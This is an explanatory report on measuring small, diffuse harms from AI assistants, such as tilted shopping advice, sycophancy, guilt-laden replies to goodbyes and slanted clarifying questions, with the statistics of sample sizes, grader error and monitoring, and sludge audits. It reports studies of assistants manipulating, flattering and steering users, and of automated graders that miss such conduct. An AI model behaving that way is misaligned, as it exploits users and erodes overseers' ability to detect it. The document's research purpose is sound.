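# Detecting small, diffuse harms that AI assistants impose on users over time

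## What small, diffuse harms are and why single conversations hide them

A diffuse harm is slight in each interaction but adds up over time or across many people. A bank that rounds every fee up by a penny causes this kind of harm. AI assistants that people use for general help or company can cause it too, by biasing their recommendations, flattering users, prolonging conversations or making some options tedious to reach. These harms are hard to detect because people usually check an assistant by reading its replies, and each reply may be fine on its own.

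Imagine a woman who uses the same assistant most days for a year. When she asks where to buy things, it recommends one shop slightly more often than price and quality justify. When she describes quarrels with her sister, it takes her side a little too readily. When she writes that she has to go, it tends to ask another question.

A reviewer who checks each of these replies on its own finds nothing false and no broken content rule, so all three pass. The shop exists, stocks the item and charges a reasonable price. The sister may well have been unfair, and the reviewer has heard only one side of it. A helpful person might ask the parting question ("Shall I turn that into a packing list?"). The reviewer is right in a sense, since no single reply did the user any measurable harm. Over the year, though, she may have lost some money, a number of evenings and perhaps a little of her willingness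 to hear her sister out.

### Terms for influence and for ways of finding it

Several terms for what this assistant does come from behavioural economics. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any option or changing prices much. For example, if she has said she wants to save money, the assistant nudges her by listing the refurbished phone first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, meant it for changes that leave people better off by their own judgement.

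Sludge is friction, such as extra steps, waiting or confusion, that makes it harder for people to get what they want. Thaler's example, in an article from the University of Chicago, is a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel. An assistant produces sludge if a user asks how to end a subscription and has to answer three clarifying questions before getting the link. According to Newall's *What is sludge?* (2022), Sunstein uses the word only for friction, some of which is beneficial, while Thaler once applied it to Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. Sunstein's narrower sense is better for measurement because an auditor can count steps and minutes.

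A dark pattern is a design that benefits the provider by steering users towards choices they would not otherwise make. On a website, it may be a ready-ticked box that signs the customer up for a mailing list. In a conversation, it can be a single sentence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps and found that the apps answered 37% of them with one of six tactics for keeping the user there, including guilt and "before you go" messages. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and described patterns that exploit the urge to tend a relationship and serve the product at the user's expense. The same default or friendly question can be a nudge or a dark pattern depending on whose interest it serves, and a transcript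 rarely shows whose interest that is.

General-purpose assistants have had milder versions of the same habit. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI released an update in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT, such as "You'll never believe…". Single phrases of this sort are hard to condemn. The grading instructions in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in assistants, count "Feel free to reach out anytime" as a hook when no concrete task calls for it, but hotel receptionists routinely say similar things.

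Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons she can inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) emphasises that the target does not fully notice or understand the influence. Suppose the woman once confided that she dreads seeming stingy. If the assistant brings up what her friends will think whenever she hesitates over an expensive present, it is manipulating her. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not this is warranted. For example, the assistant might read two sentences about the sister's birthday party and assure the woman that she was right to stay away.

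In red-teaming, testers try to elicit bad behaviour and record each incident. A red-teamer might pose as a lonely user, say goodbye in twenty different ways and keep the most alarming reply. An aggregate metric is a quantity computed over many conversations or users, such as the share of goodbyes after which the assistant pleads with the user to stay.

Newall illustrates the difference with an example from online gambling. The Behavioural Insights Team, a former British government unit, studied the menus gamblers use to set deposit limits. Some menus offered limits as high as £100,000 a month. When the team replaced the menu with an empty box, the average limit fell by 40%. Testing the menu for faults would not have revealed this effect, because the menu worked properly.

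### Four ways a harm can hide

Someone who reads conversations one at a time misses diffuse harms for different reasons. Some harms are slight biases that show only across many conversations, and some build up with repeated exposure. Others lie in what the assistant leaves out, or fall mostly on a few people.

The favoured shop is a tilt, and a tilt exists only as a rate. Suppose a neutral assistant would name the shop in 20% of her shopping questions and hers names it in 24%. Over fifty questions a year that makes twelve mentions where ten were due, and chance alone often moves such a count by two or three. Among a million users who ask as often as she does, the same four percentage points make two million extra recommendations. (How many observations it takes to establish so small a difference is a matter of arithmetic that comes next.)

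AI shopping advice varies enough from one answer to the next to hide a small bias toward particular products. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, three times each. For ChatGPT, on average only about 18% of the products named across two answers to the same question appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Yet ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference ("my pick would be…") in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, so a buyer gets a confident recommendation that might well have been different an hour later. The audit measured variation and did not test whether any advertiser gained from it, but OpenAI does sell advertising in ChatGPT and extended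 it to 31 European markets in August 2026.

Sycophancy is also easier to detect across many replies than in one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, observe that excessive agreement is hard to judge in any one reply because personal questions have no correct answer to check against. They therefore compared rates. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The average rate for 11 AI models was 47% higher, but this difference can't show which individual endorsements were excessive.

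Unlike a tilt, a dose has to reach the same person again and again. If a million people each saw the tilted shop recommendation once, the total loss would be much the same, but the flattery about the sister matters chiefly because one woman hears it all year. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) separates harms that a single reply causes from those that need many turns or a long period, and notes that in the slower cases there may be no individual output to flag as wrong. The total harm is not always the sum of the harm from each reply, and the order of the replies matters as well as their number. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that repeating an answer can change how credible it seems, that a request may persuade more once trust has grown, and that a later reply can undo an earlier mistake.

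Omission is the hardest of the four to detect, because the evidence of harm lies in something that nobody wrote. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) illustrates this with a small artificial case. A shopping assistant offers two pairs of headphones with equal battery life. Pair A is strong on one attribute and pair B is strong on comfort. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two simulated buyers truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and both get pair B. One buyer cares most about comfort, so B is worth 0.80 to them on the test's payoff scale and A only 0.53. The other cares most about the attribute that the question left out, so A is worth 0.76 to them and B only 0.53. The question, answer and recommendation are identical in both transcripts, so the transcripts can't show which buyer got the wrong headphones.

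Li then ran 40 such cases with language models asking the questions. Telling the questioner that the platform would profit from one product, while asking it to stay helpful, changed no choices. Explicitly instructing it to leave out the rival's strength raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40% to 70%. An automated grader, a language model that labels conversations, checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found the recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in every one. When separately asked whether the question covered the relevant trade-off, it marked all 20 as failing. So a reviewer who knows the alternatives can catch this kind of omission if asked to check coverage. The test is not evidence that any existing shop does this.

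Its results also show how an average can hide concentrated losses. The slanted question lowered the average payoff by about 0.055, but 12 of the 40 cases carried the whole loss, at roughly 0.18 each, and the other 28 were unaffected. An average can even rise when a few users lose a lot. If 98 out of 100 users gain a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale of well-being and the other two lose three points each, the mean goes up. Looking at subgroups is the obvious remedy, but Li, Jiang and Liu caution that badly designed subgroup analysis produces unreliable findings. With enough subgroups, at least one will appear to have been harmed, even if none was.

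### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use, when safety assessments prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They offer three reasons why such harms are hard to see.

Small, diffuse harms are harder to notice than dangerous answers. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and share it, but a slow change in someone's confidence or openness to other views leaves nothing comparable to show. The cause of such a change is also hard to establish, because people bring their own troubles to an assistant. If a user grows more isolated over a year, the assistant may have contributed, she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both may be true. These harms are also harder to measure. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring rule that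 anyone can repeat, while researchers studying change in people have to choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline, and then decide how much variation is meaningful.

How much each of the three matters depends on the case. Attribution is most of the problem in the quarrel with the sister, but only a minor one for the favoured shop, because the provider could compare the assistant with a version that doesn't favour the shop.

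The paper is a position paper that argues largely by analogy with social media, and it does not show that the harms it describes are common. Its central point still holds because it is about what testing can establish. Finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Longer test conversations do not fix this if the grader labels only the final answer. An obvious objection is that following people for months could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the amount of evidence should depend on the system's role, so a persistent personal adviser needs far more than a tool for one bounded task. They also concede that detecting a pattern in someone's life may require keeping a sensitive record of it.

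In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call a risk synchronic if it is visible at a certain moment and diachronic if it builds up through continued use or through changes in the user. Their example is a user who gives ten signs of mental distress. Within one session, an uninterrupted stretch of conversation, the signs may reflect curiosity about the subject, but spread over ten weekly sessions, they may point to a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a system that tracks length but not dates cannot tell them apart.

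The example is hypothetical, and the opposite conclusion is also possible, since ten such remarks in one night might be an emergency. Either way, the dates add information that isn't in the remarks themselves, and a reviewer who receives only one of the ten sessions doesn't see the other dates.

### Telling harm from ordinary influence

A user who changes has not necessarily been harmed. People ask for advice in order to change their minds or their behaviour, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues agree, arguing that persuasion by good reasons is not manipulation and that the questions to ask are whether the assistant repeatedly hides alternatives, exploits worries the user disclosed earlier or steers her towards an aim it has not revealed. Even a commercial slant can be harmless in a given case. In 16 of the 40 cases in Jiapeng Li's test,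 the sponsored product was the best one for the buyer, so the slanted question did not leave the buyer worse off.

An evaluator therefore has to make some choices before measuring anything, starting with the adverse outcome. Buying more from that shop is only a change, but paying more than she would have for an equivalent item elsewhere is a loss that someone can check. For the late-night conversations, the outcome might be lost sleep, or time she later says she regrets. Minutes of use are not a suitable measure, because she could spend just as long on a conversation she enjoys as on one she feels trapped in. The law applies a different standard for what counts as harm.

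The choice of baseline is contentious. Cheng and colleagues used popular answers on Reddit and answers from professional advice columnists, which they acknowledge probably reflect American norms. The models would look even more sycophantic against the norms of a blunter culture. The baseline could also be a neutral version of the same assistant, or the woman's own behaviour before she began using it, although Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals shift over months for reasons unrelated to software.

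How long a study needs to observe users depends on the suspected mechanism. A slight bias across many conversations can show up in a single day's traffic if there is enough of it. Harm that builds up with repeated use can't, which is why some trials follow users for weeks. The user's own judgment may also change in that time. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that a person can come to see as harmful what she earlier found helpful, which an audit with a fixed definition of harm would miss. For example, she might find it comforting in March that the assistant takes her side against her sister, but think by December that this harmed her.

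Finally, the evaluator should name the affected group in advance, partly to avoid being tempted to look for a harmed subgroup afterwards. The group is everyone who asks for shopping advice in the shop example, but it may be only the few people who find it hard to leave in the example of the parting questions. A study of a few hundred typical users could easily include almost none of those people.

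## How many observations a small effect needs

To check whether an assistant favours one shop, an investigator can ask it and a neutral version shopping questions and count how often each names the shop. Suppose the neutral version names it in 50% of conversations and the suspect version in 55%. Both percentages would vary by chance from one set of conversations to the next, so the investigator needs enough conversations to distinguish the five-point gap from chance variation.

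How many depends on which mistakes the investigator will tolerate. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the statistical power). Stevenson's *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021) contains the standard formula for comparing two rates, and a slightly simplified form of it is:

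n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of conversations for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is largest when p is a half. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Both are distances along the bell curve, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For rates of 50% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 conversations per version.

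Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed. Detecting a tilt from 50% to 51% takes about 39,200 conversations per version. Detecting the favoured shop's rise from 20% to 24% in the earlier example takes about 1,680. At fifty shopping questions a year, the woman would need more than thirty years to produce that many herself.

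With 100 conversations per version, an investigator would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the five-point tilt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore reports the smallest change that each of its tests would detect 80% of the time. That change equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84), or about 20 percentage points with 100 conversations per version. A test this small could find no significant difference even if the true tilt were ten points.

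Asking both versions the same questions somewhat reduces how many are needed, because some questions call for the shop whichever version answers. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), pairing the answers by question cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Under the same assumptions, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. This assumes that a model answers the same question the same way every time. If its answers vary, the smallest gap that 198 questions can detect is 13.2 points when each is asked once, and 7.5 points when each is asked ten times. Further repeats help little, because there are still only 198 different questions.

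### Differences in averages

Loneliness and confidence are matters of degree, so researchers compare average scores. The effect size d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* gives the formula for the number of people per group. Written in terms of d, with the same significance level and power, it comes to:

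n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, takes about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.30, the size used to plan one trial of personalised assistants, takes about 175 per group. An effect of 0.034, the size found in a trial of covert persuasion, takes about 13,600 per group. An effect that small would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

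Measuring everyone before the study starts can reduce the number of people needed. Much of the difference between people's final scores was already there at the start, and adjusting for starting scores removes that part. If r is the correlation between starting and final scores, the adjustment multiplies the required number by (1 − r²). With r = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.51, so a study that needed 13,600 people per group would need about 6,900.

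*OPTIMUM*, a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs in cancer patients, calculated its sample size this way. Its researchers wanted to detect a difference of 8 points in a health score with a standard deviation of 23.6, so d was 0.34. At a correlation (r) of 0.7, the formula gives about 137 patients per group without the adjustment and 70 with it, close to the protocol's 71. The reduction shrinks quickly as r falls, to only 9% at r = 0.3. Correlations tend to weaken as the gap between two measurements grows, so a study lasting many months may gain less from the adjustment than a short one.

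### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a tester says goodbye to a companion app in 500 separate conversations and it never guilt-trips her for leaving. If the true rate of guilt-tripping is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of 500 clean ones is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the test can't rule out any rate below that. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the rate after n clean trials is about 3 ÷ n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At a rate of 0.6%, a million goodbyes would contain about 6,000 incidents. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations.

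Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies within subgroups. If the tester posed as a lonely user in only 50 of her 500 conversations, the limit for lonely users is 6%.

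A harm that is rare in any one conversation can still reach most users eventually. If each conversation has a 1% chance of containing an incident, a user has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one incident in 100 conversations. This holds only if the conversations are independent, and they often are not, because a user brings the same worries and phrasing each time and an assistant with a memory may carry a habit from one conversation to the next.

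How the risk is divided among users matters a lot. Suppose a tenth of users face a 10% chance of an incident in every conversation and the rest face none. The average is still 1% per conversation, but after 100 conversations only about 10% of users have had an incident. If instead 1% of users have an incident in every conversation and the rest have none, the share stays at 1%. All three cases average one incident per user, but in the last a few people have had a hundred each, which is probably much worse for harm that builds up with repetition. The rate per conversation is the same in all three cases, so an investigator also has to count incidents per user.

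### Rare behaviour and automated graders

Companies and researchers use automated graders because nobody can read millions of conversations. A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable ones it passes. Even a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity does poorly on a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand.

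If a behaviour is present in 100 of 100,000 conversations, a grader might flag 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. It would then flag 1,089 conversations in total, or about 1.1%, and only 8% of its flags would be correct. The true prevalence is 0.1%, so using the flag rate as the prevalence would overstate it about elevenfold.

It is possible to work backwards from the flag rate. Write π for the true prevalence, f for the share flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flags are the true ones plus the false ones:

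f = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

π = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, the correct 0.1%. The trouble is that someone has to estimate Se and Sp from conversations that people have labelled by hand. Suppose the 99% specificity comes from 400 acceptable conversations, of which the grader wrongly flagged four. The true specificity could then plausibly be anywhere from about 97.5% to 99.7%. The same flag rate of 1.089% gives very different answers within that range:

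| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.88% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 98.5% | −0.46% |

The last figure is impossible, and the first is nearly nine times the true prevalence. Grading another million conversations would not reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the 400 labeled conversations. People would have to label about 48,000 acceptable conversations to estimate the prevalence to within 0.1 percentage points.

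Epidemiologists have repeatedly faced this problem. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the test's specificity was estimated from 32 uninfected people. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed a Californian survey in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the test's error rates, the 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%, so nearly all the positives might have been false.

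*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to automated graders and gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand-labelled examples. In one of its cases, about 200 such examples are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That may be precise enough to measure a behaviour found in a third of replies, but it is far too wide for one found in one reply in a thousand.

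For rare behaviour, having people read the flagged conversations is usually better. In the example, they would confirm 90 of the 1,089, so the prevalence is at least 0.09%, whatever the grader's specificity. Estimating what the grader missed is harder, because the ten missed cases are among 98,911 unflagged conversations. This method also can't be used if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader with a sensitivity of roughly 20% and concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true prevalence.

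When two versions of an assistant are compared, a grader's false flags roughly cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both. It may not, because the new version may write differently. If specificity is 99% on the old version's replies and 98.8% on the new one's, the flag rate rises by 0.2 points, twice the prevalence in the example, without any change in behaviour. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the errors differed. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's (1 is no better than guessing). A correction that used one set of error rates for both models made the better one look worse.

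The choice of grader is another source of error that collecting more conversations doesn't reduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three graders score the same replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Across his safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Averaging over several graders helped much more than running one grader repeatedly.

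### Many conversations from one user

The sample sizes above count independent conversations. Ten conversations with one user carry less information than ten with different users, because she asks similar things in similar ways. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between conversations of the same user, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. With ten conversations per user and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so each version needs about 4,370 conversations from 437 users instead of 1,560 independent conversations. Adding more conversations per user soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.2, a thousand conversations from one user give only about as much information as five independent ones.

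A value of 0.2 may be too low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but for groups of different people, such as students in one seminar. Repeated measurements of the same person can be much more alike. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development*, which measured children up to age four, had 13 measurements per child with a correlation of 0.57. By the formula, those 13 were equivalent to about 1.7 independent measurements.

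Scripted tests have the same problem when testers write many prompts from one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time. Likewise, a hundred rewordings of "I have to go now" are closer to one independent test than to a hundred.

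Investigators can avoid much of this loss by giving each user both versions in random order, so that her habits affect both equally. This works for a biased recommendation but not for flattery that builds up over months, because the effects of the first version would carry over into the second.

### Many metrics and repeated checks

A company that watches twenty independent metrics has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one cross the 5% threshold even if none has really changed. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by twenty. This nearly doubles the sample needed for each metric, from 1,560 conversations per version to almost 3,000 in the first example.

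Two less strict corrections start from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. Holm's method compares the smallest of the twenty p-values with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first that is above its threshold. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. It probably suits a search for harms better, provided that someone retests whatever it flags, because missing a harm is usually worse than running a second test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison the user ran. Correcting only the comparisons that someone chose to report would let through more false alarms than the method is meant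 to allow.

Merging all the metrics into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide the effect. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not move, though two of the seven had clearly shifted. He then wrote new questions for those two and tested again. On one of them, self-interested behaviour, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal because a metric that stands out among several often does so partly by chance, which is a good reason to confirm any such finding on fresh data.

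Checking one metric every day also increases the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) repeated an ordinary significance test on a moving window of data in which nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one data set and 67% on another.

A cumulative-sum chart is an older and better method for continuous monitoring. It adds up small excesses over a baseline:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

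Sₜ is the running total on day t, xₜ is that day's rate, μ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. Suppose an app handles 1,000 goodbyes a day and normally pleads with the user to stay in 5% of them, but an update raises this to 6%. One day's rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a single day's data would usually not reveal the increase. With k at half a point and h at three points, the total rises by half a point a day on average and triggers the alarm after about a week. False alarms would be years apart. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

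The chart needs a baseline from before the harm began. If the assistant has favoured the shop since launch, the chart's total never rises. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in long dialogues, where performance declined from the first turn, leaving no normal period for comparison. Even in dialogues without that early decline, a chart tuned on one model caught only 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third.

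Newer sequential tests let an investigator check the data as often as she likes. They keep a running measure of the evidence. If nothing has changed, the chance that this measure ever passes the alarm level stays below a fixed limit, such as 5%. In *Who Drifted*, a test of this kind kept false alarms within its limit and caught subtle changes that a method related to the cumulative-sum chart mostly missed. The paper also notes that the grader may have changed while the assistant stayed the same.

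### Averages that hide a harmed minority

A harm that falls on few people looks small in an average, and each time the share of people affected halves, the sample needed to detect it quadruples. If 5% of users become considerably lonelier (d = 0.8) and nobody else is affected, the average effect is 0.04, and detecting it takes about 9,800 people per group. If the researchers could tell in advance who was vulnerable, 25 such people per group would be enough. They would have to screen about 500 people to find each 25, which is still far fewer than 9,800. If the assistant also makes other users less lonely, the average effect may be zero, and then no sample is large enough to detect the harm from the average.

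Searching every possible subgroup afterwards brings back the problem of running many tests. If researchers can't identify the vulnerable users in advance, they can compare the share of users in each version who got worse by more than a stated amount. This works if the harm to the few vulnerable users is large compared with people's ordinary ups and downs.

### The smallest effect worth finding

With enough data, almost any difference becomes detectable. A company with ten million users on each version could detect an effect of d = 0.00125. On a 100-point well-being scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is a fortieth of a point, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life. Significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, so someone has to decide separately how large a difference matters, preferably before seeing the results.

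For harm to individuals, the threshold can be based on what matters to the people affected. The 8 points in the *OPTIMUM* trial were the smallest difference in the health score that its researchers considered clinically important, a figure they took from published reference values. Measures of loneliness or dependence on an assistant need a similar standard, such as the smallest change that users say has made a difference to them.

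A per-person threshold doesn't work for a tilt, because each loss may be trivial while the total is large. A threshold on total losses makes more sense. Suppose a regulator would act on $5 million of consumer losses a year, users have 50 million shopping conversations a year, and each extra recommendation of the favoured shop costs the buyer $2 on average. Losses would reach $5 million with 2.5 million extra recommendations, which is a tilt of five percentage points. Some people think a million losses of a few dollars are not as bad as one ruinous loss, and would set the threshold higher.

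Once there is a threshold, an investigator can also show that an effect is too small to matter, but only if the whole interval around the estimate lies inside the threshold. An insignificant result is not enough. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own threshold. If there is no tilt, showing that any tilt is smaller than five points takes about 1,710 conversations per version, which is slightly more than detecting a five-point tilt takes and which an outside auditor could collect. If the regulator would act on $500,000, the threshold drops to half a point, and detecting a tilt that small would take about 157,000 conversations per version, which in practice probably only the company could collect.

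## Sludge audits: measuring friction step by step

An outside auditor can find out how hard it is to cancel a subscription by trying to cancel one, even though she probably can't collect enough conversations to detect a half-point tilt. Behavioural scientists call this a sludge audit, a step-by-step measurement of the time and effort a process takes and the distress it causes its users.

The idea of sludge audits came from paperwork. *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2018) put the paperwork that the US government imposed in 2015 at 9.78 billion hours, or about 30 hours per resident. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) proposed that companies and public institutions regularly catalogue such burdens and decide which to reduce. Sunstein argued that institutions underestimate the damage because they forget how easily people put things off and how little attention people have to spare. *Using Behavioural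 Insights to bust Sludge and support our clients* (Chan and Wong, 2023) gives an example from the UK tax authority. Response rates rose by 20% when its letters directed people straight to a form instead of to the web page that held it, which saved them one click.

### From proposal to government practice

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) turned the proposal into a method, which the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit describes in *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*. An auditor maps everything a customer has to do, then records how long each step takes and what that time costs the customer and the government. She also rates each step on "sludge scales", which cover the customer's experience. The unit's example of a bad process is a simple application that requires four hours of searching and reading, two calls to a helpline and three forms of identification.

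One of its early audits covered a programme that gives away trees. The changes that followed cut the time customers spent on an order by 73%, a saving the unit valued at $213 per order. If the value is proportional to the time, the effort of ordering was worth about $292 before the changes and about $79 after. The dollar figures, unlike the 73%, depend on the hourly rate someone chose. In another case, applicants for building licences made 32% fewer follow-up enquiries after the licensing team rewrote its communications. This result is harder to interpret, because enquiries can also fall when the mix of applicants changes.

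Sometimes the option that looks quicker creates more friction. *The world's first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience*, from the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit, describes customers who had forgotten a password and accepted the default, a temporary code, without realising that it would take them more time in the long run. Changing the default to a password reset led 22% more customers to choose it and saved seven minutes per customer.

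Other governments have since tried the method. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024) reviews ten case studies from a programme in which 16 teams from 14 countries audited their own services. It divides psychological cost into four kinds. Search costs arise when information is outdated or unclear, and decision costs arise when people must choose between options they can't easily tell apart. Cognitive costs are the mental work of meeting the requirements. Emotional costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy.

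OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* reports that a Brazilian team in the same programme found that a single sentence was creating friction. Many people were giving up while recovering their government login, and a notice near the end of the process told them to expect a 48-hour wait when the real wait was under 30 minutes. Counting steps would not have revealed the problem, and most of the friction an assistant creates is also in its text.

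NSW has now carried out more than 110 audits, enough to compare similar services. In *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, Galassi and Owers describe ten teams that audited their complaint processes in parallel. The time taken at the same stage varied widely, so a slow team could copy a faster one or decide that its own process had good reason to be slower. Owers runs the state's heritage agency, which cut 41 hours from its processing time after its first audit. Insiders often don't know how hard their service is to use until they try it. In a later audit there, an employee tried to nominate an item for the agency's heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate.

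### Fourteen online services and the equal clicks principle

A government that audits itself usually wants less friction, but a company may profit from it. Mills, Whittle and colleagues therefore audited 14 large online services from the outside in *Dark patterns and sludge audits* (2023). One researcher opened and deleted an account on each service in late 2022, using a throwaway email address and a browser cleared of cookies. A second researcher did the same in mid-2023 for every service except Amazon Prime, where the throwaway account could not pass verification. Both counted clicks and wrote down whatever else they noticed.

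The team sorted what they found into four kinds of dark pattern:

- A detour delays or distracts the user, as when a shop offers extra products at the checkout.
- A roundabout tires users out or sends them in circles. Some account pages, for example, offer temporary deactivation but no visible way to delete.
- A shortcut is an easy way past the friction that costs the user something, such as an "Accept All" button for tracking cookies.
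- A forced action is one the user can't avoid. The trading platform eToro, for instance, required departing customers to give feedback.

The categories overlap. The paper gives a long series of "are you sure?" checks as an example of a detour in one place and of a roundabout in another, so two auditors could easily label the same screens differently.

For a headline measure, the team proposed the equal clicks principle, which holds that a service should be as easy to leave as it is to join. They divided the clicks needed to join by the clicks needed to leave, so a ratio below 1 means that leaving is harder. Five of the services show the range:

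| Service | Join / leave, 2022 | Ratio | Join / leave, 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 / 9 | 0.56 | 5 / 24 | 0.21 |
| Spotify | 4 / 19 | 0.21 | 3 / 9 | 0.33 |
| eBay | 3 / 11 | 0.27 | 3 / 11 | 0.27 |
| TikTok | 7 / 7 | 1.00 | 9 / 7 | 1.29 |
| LinkedIn | 15 / 7 | 2.14 | 15 / 6 | 2.50 |

Leaving was harder than joining on 8 of the 14 services in the first audit and on 7 of 13 in the second. The team chose services with a bad reputation on a website that collects examples of dark patterns, so these shares don't represent online services in general.

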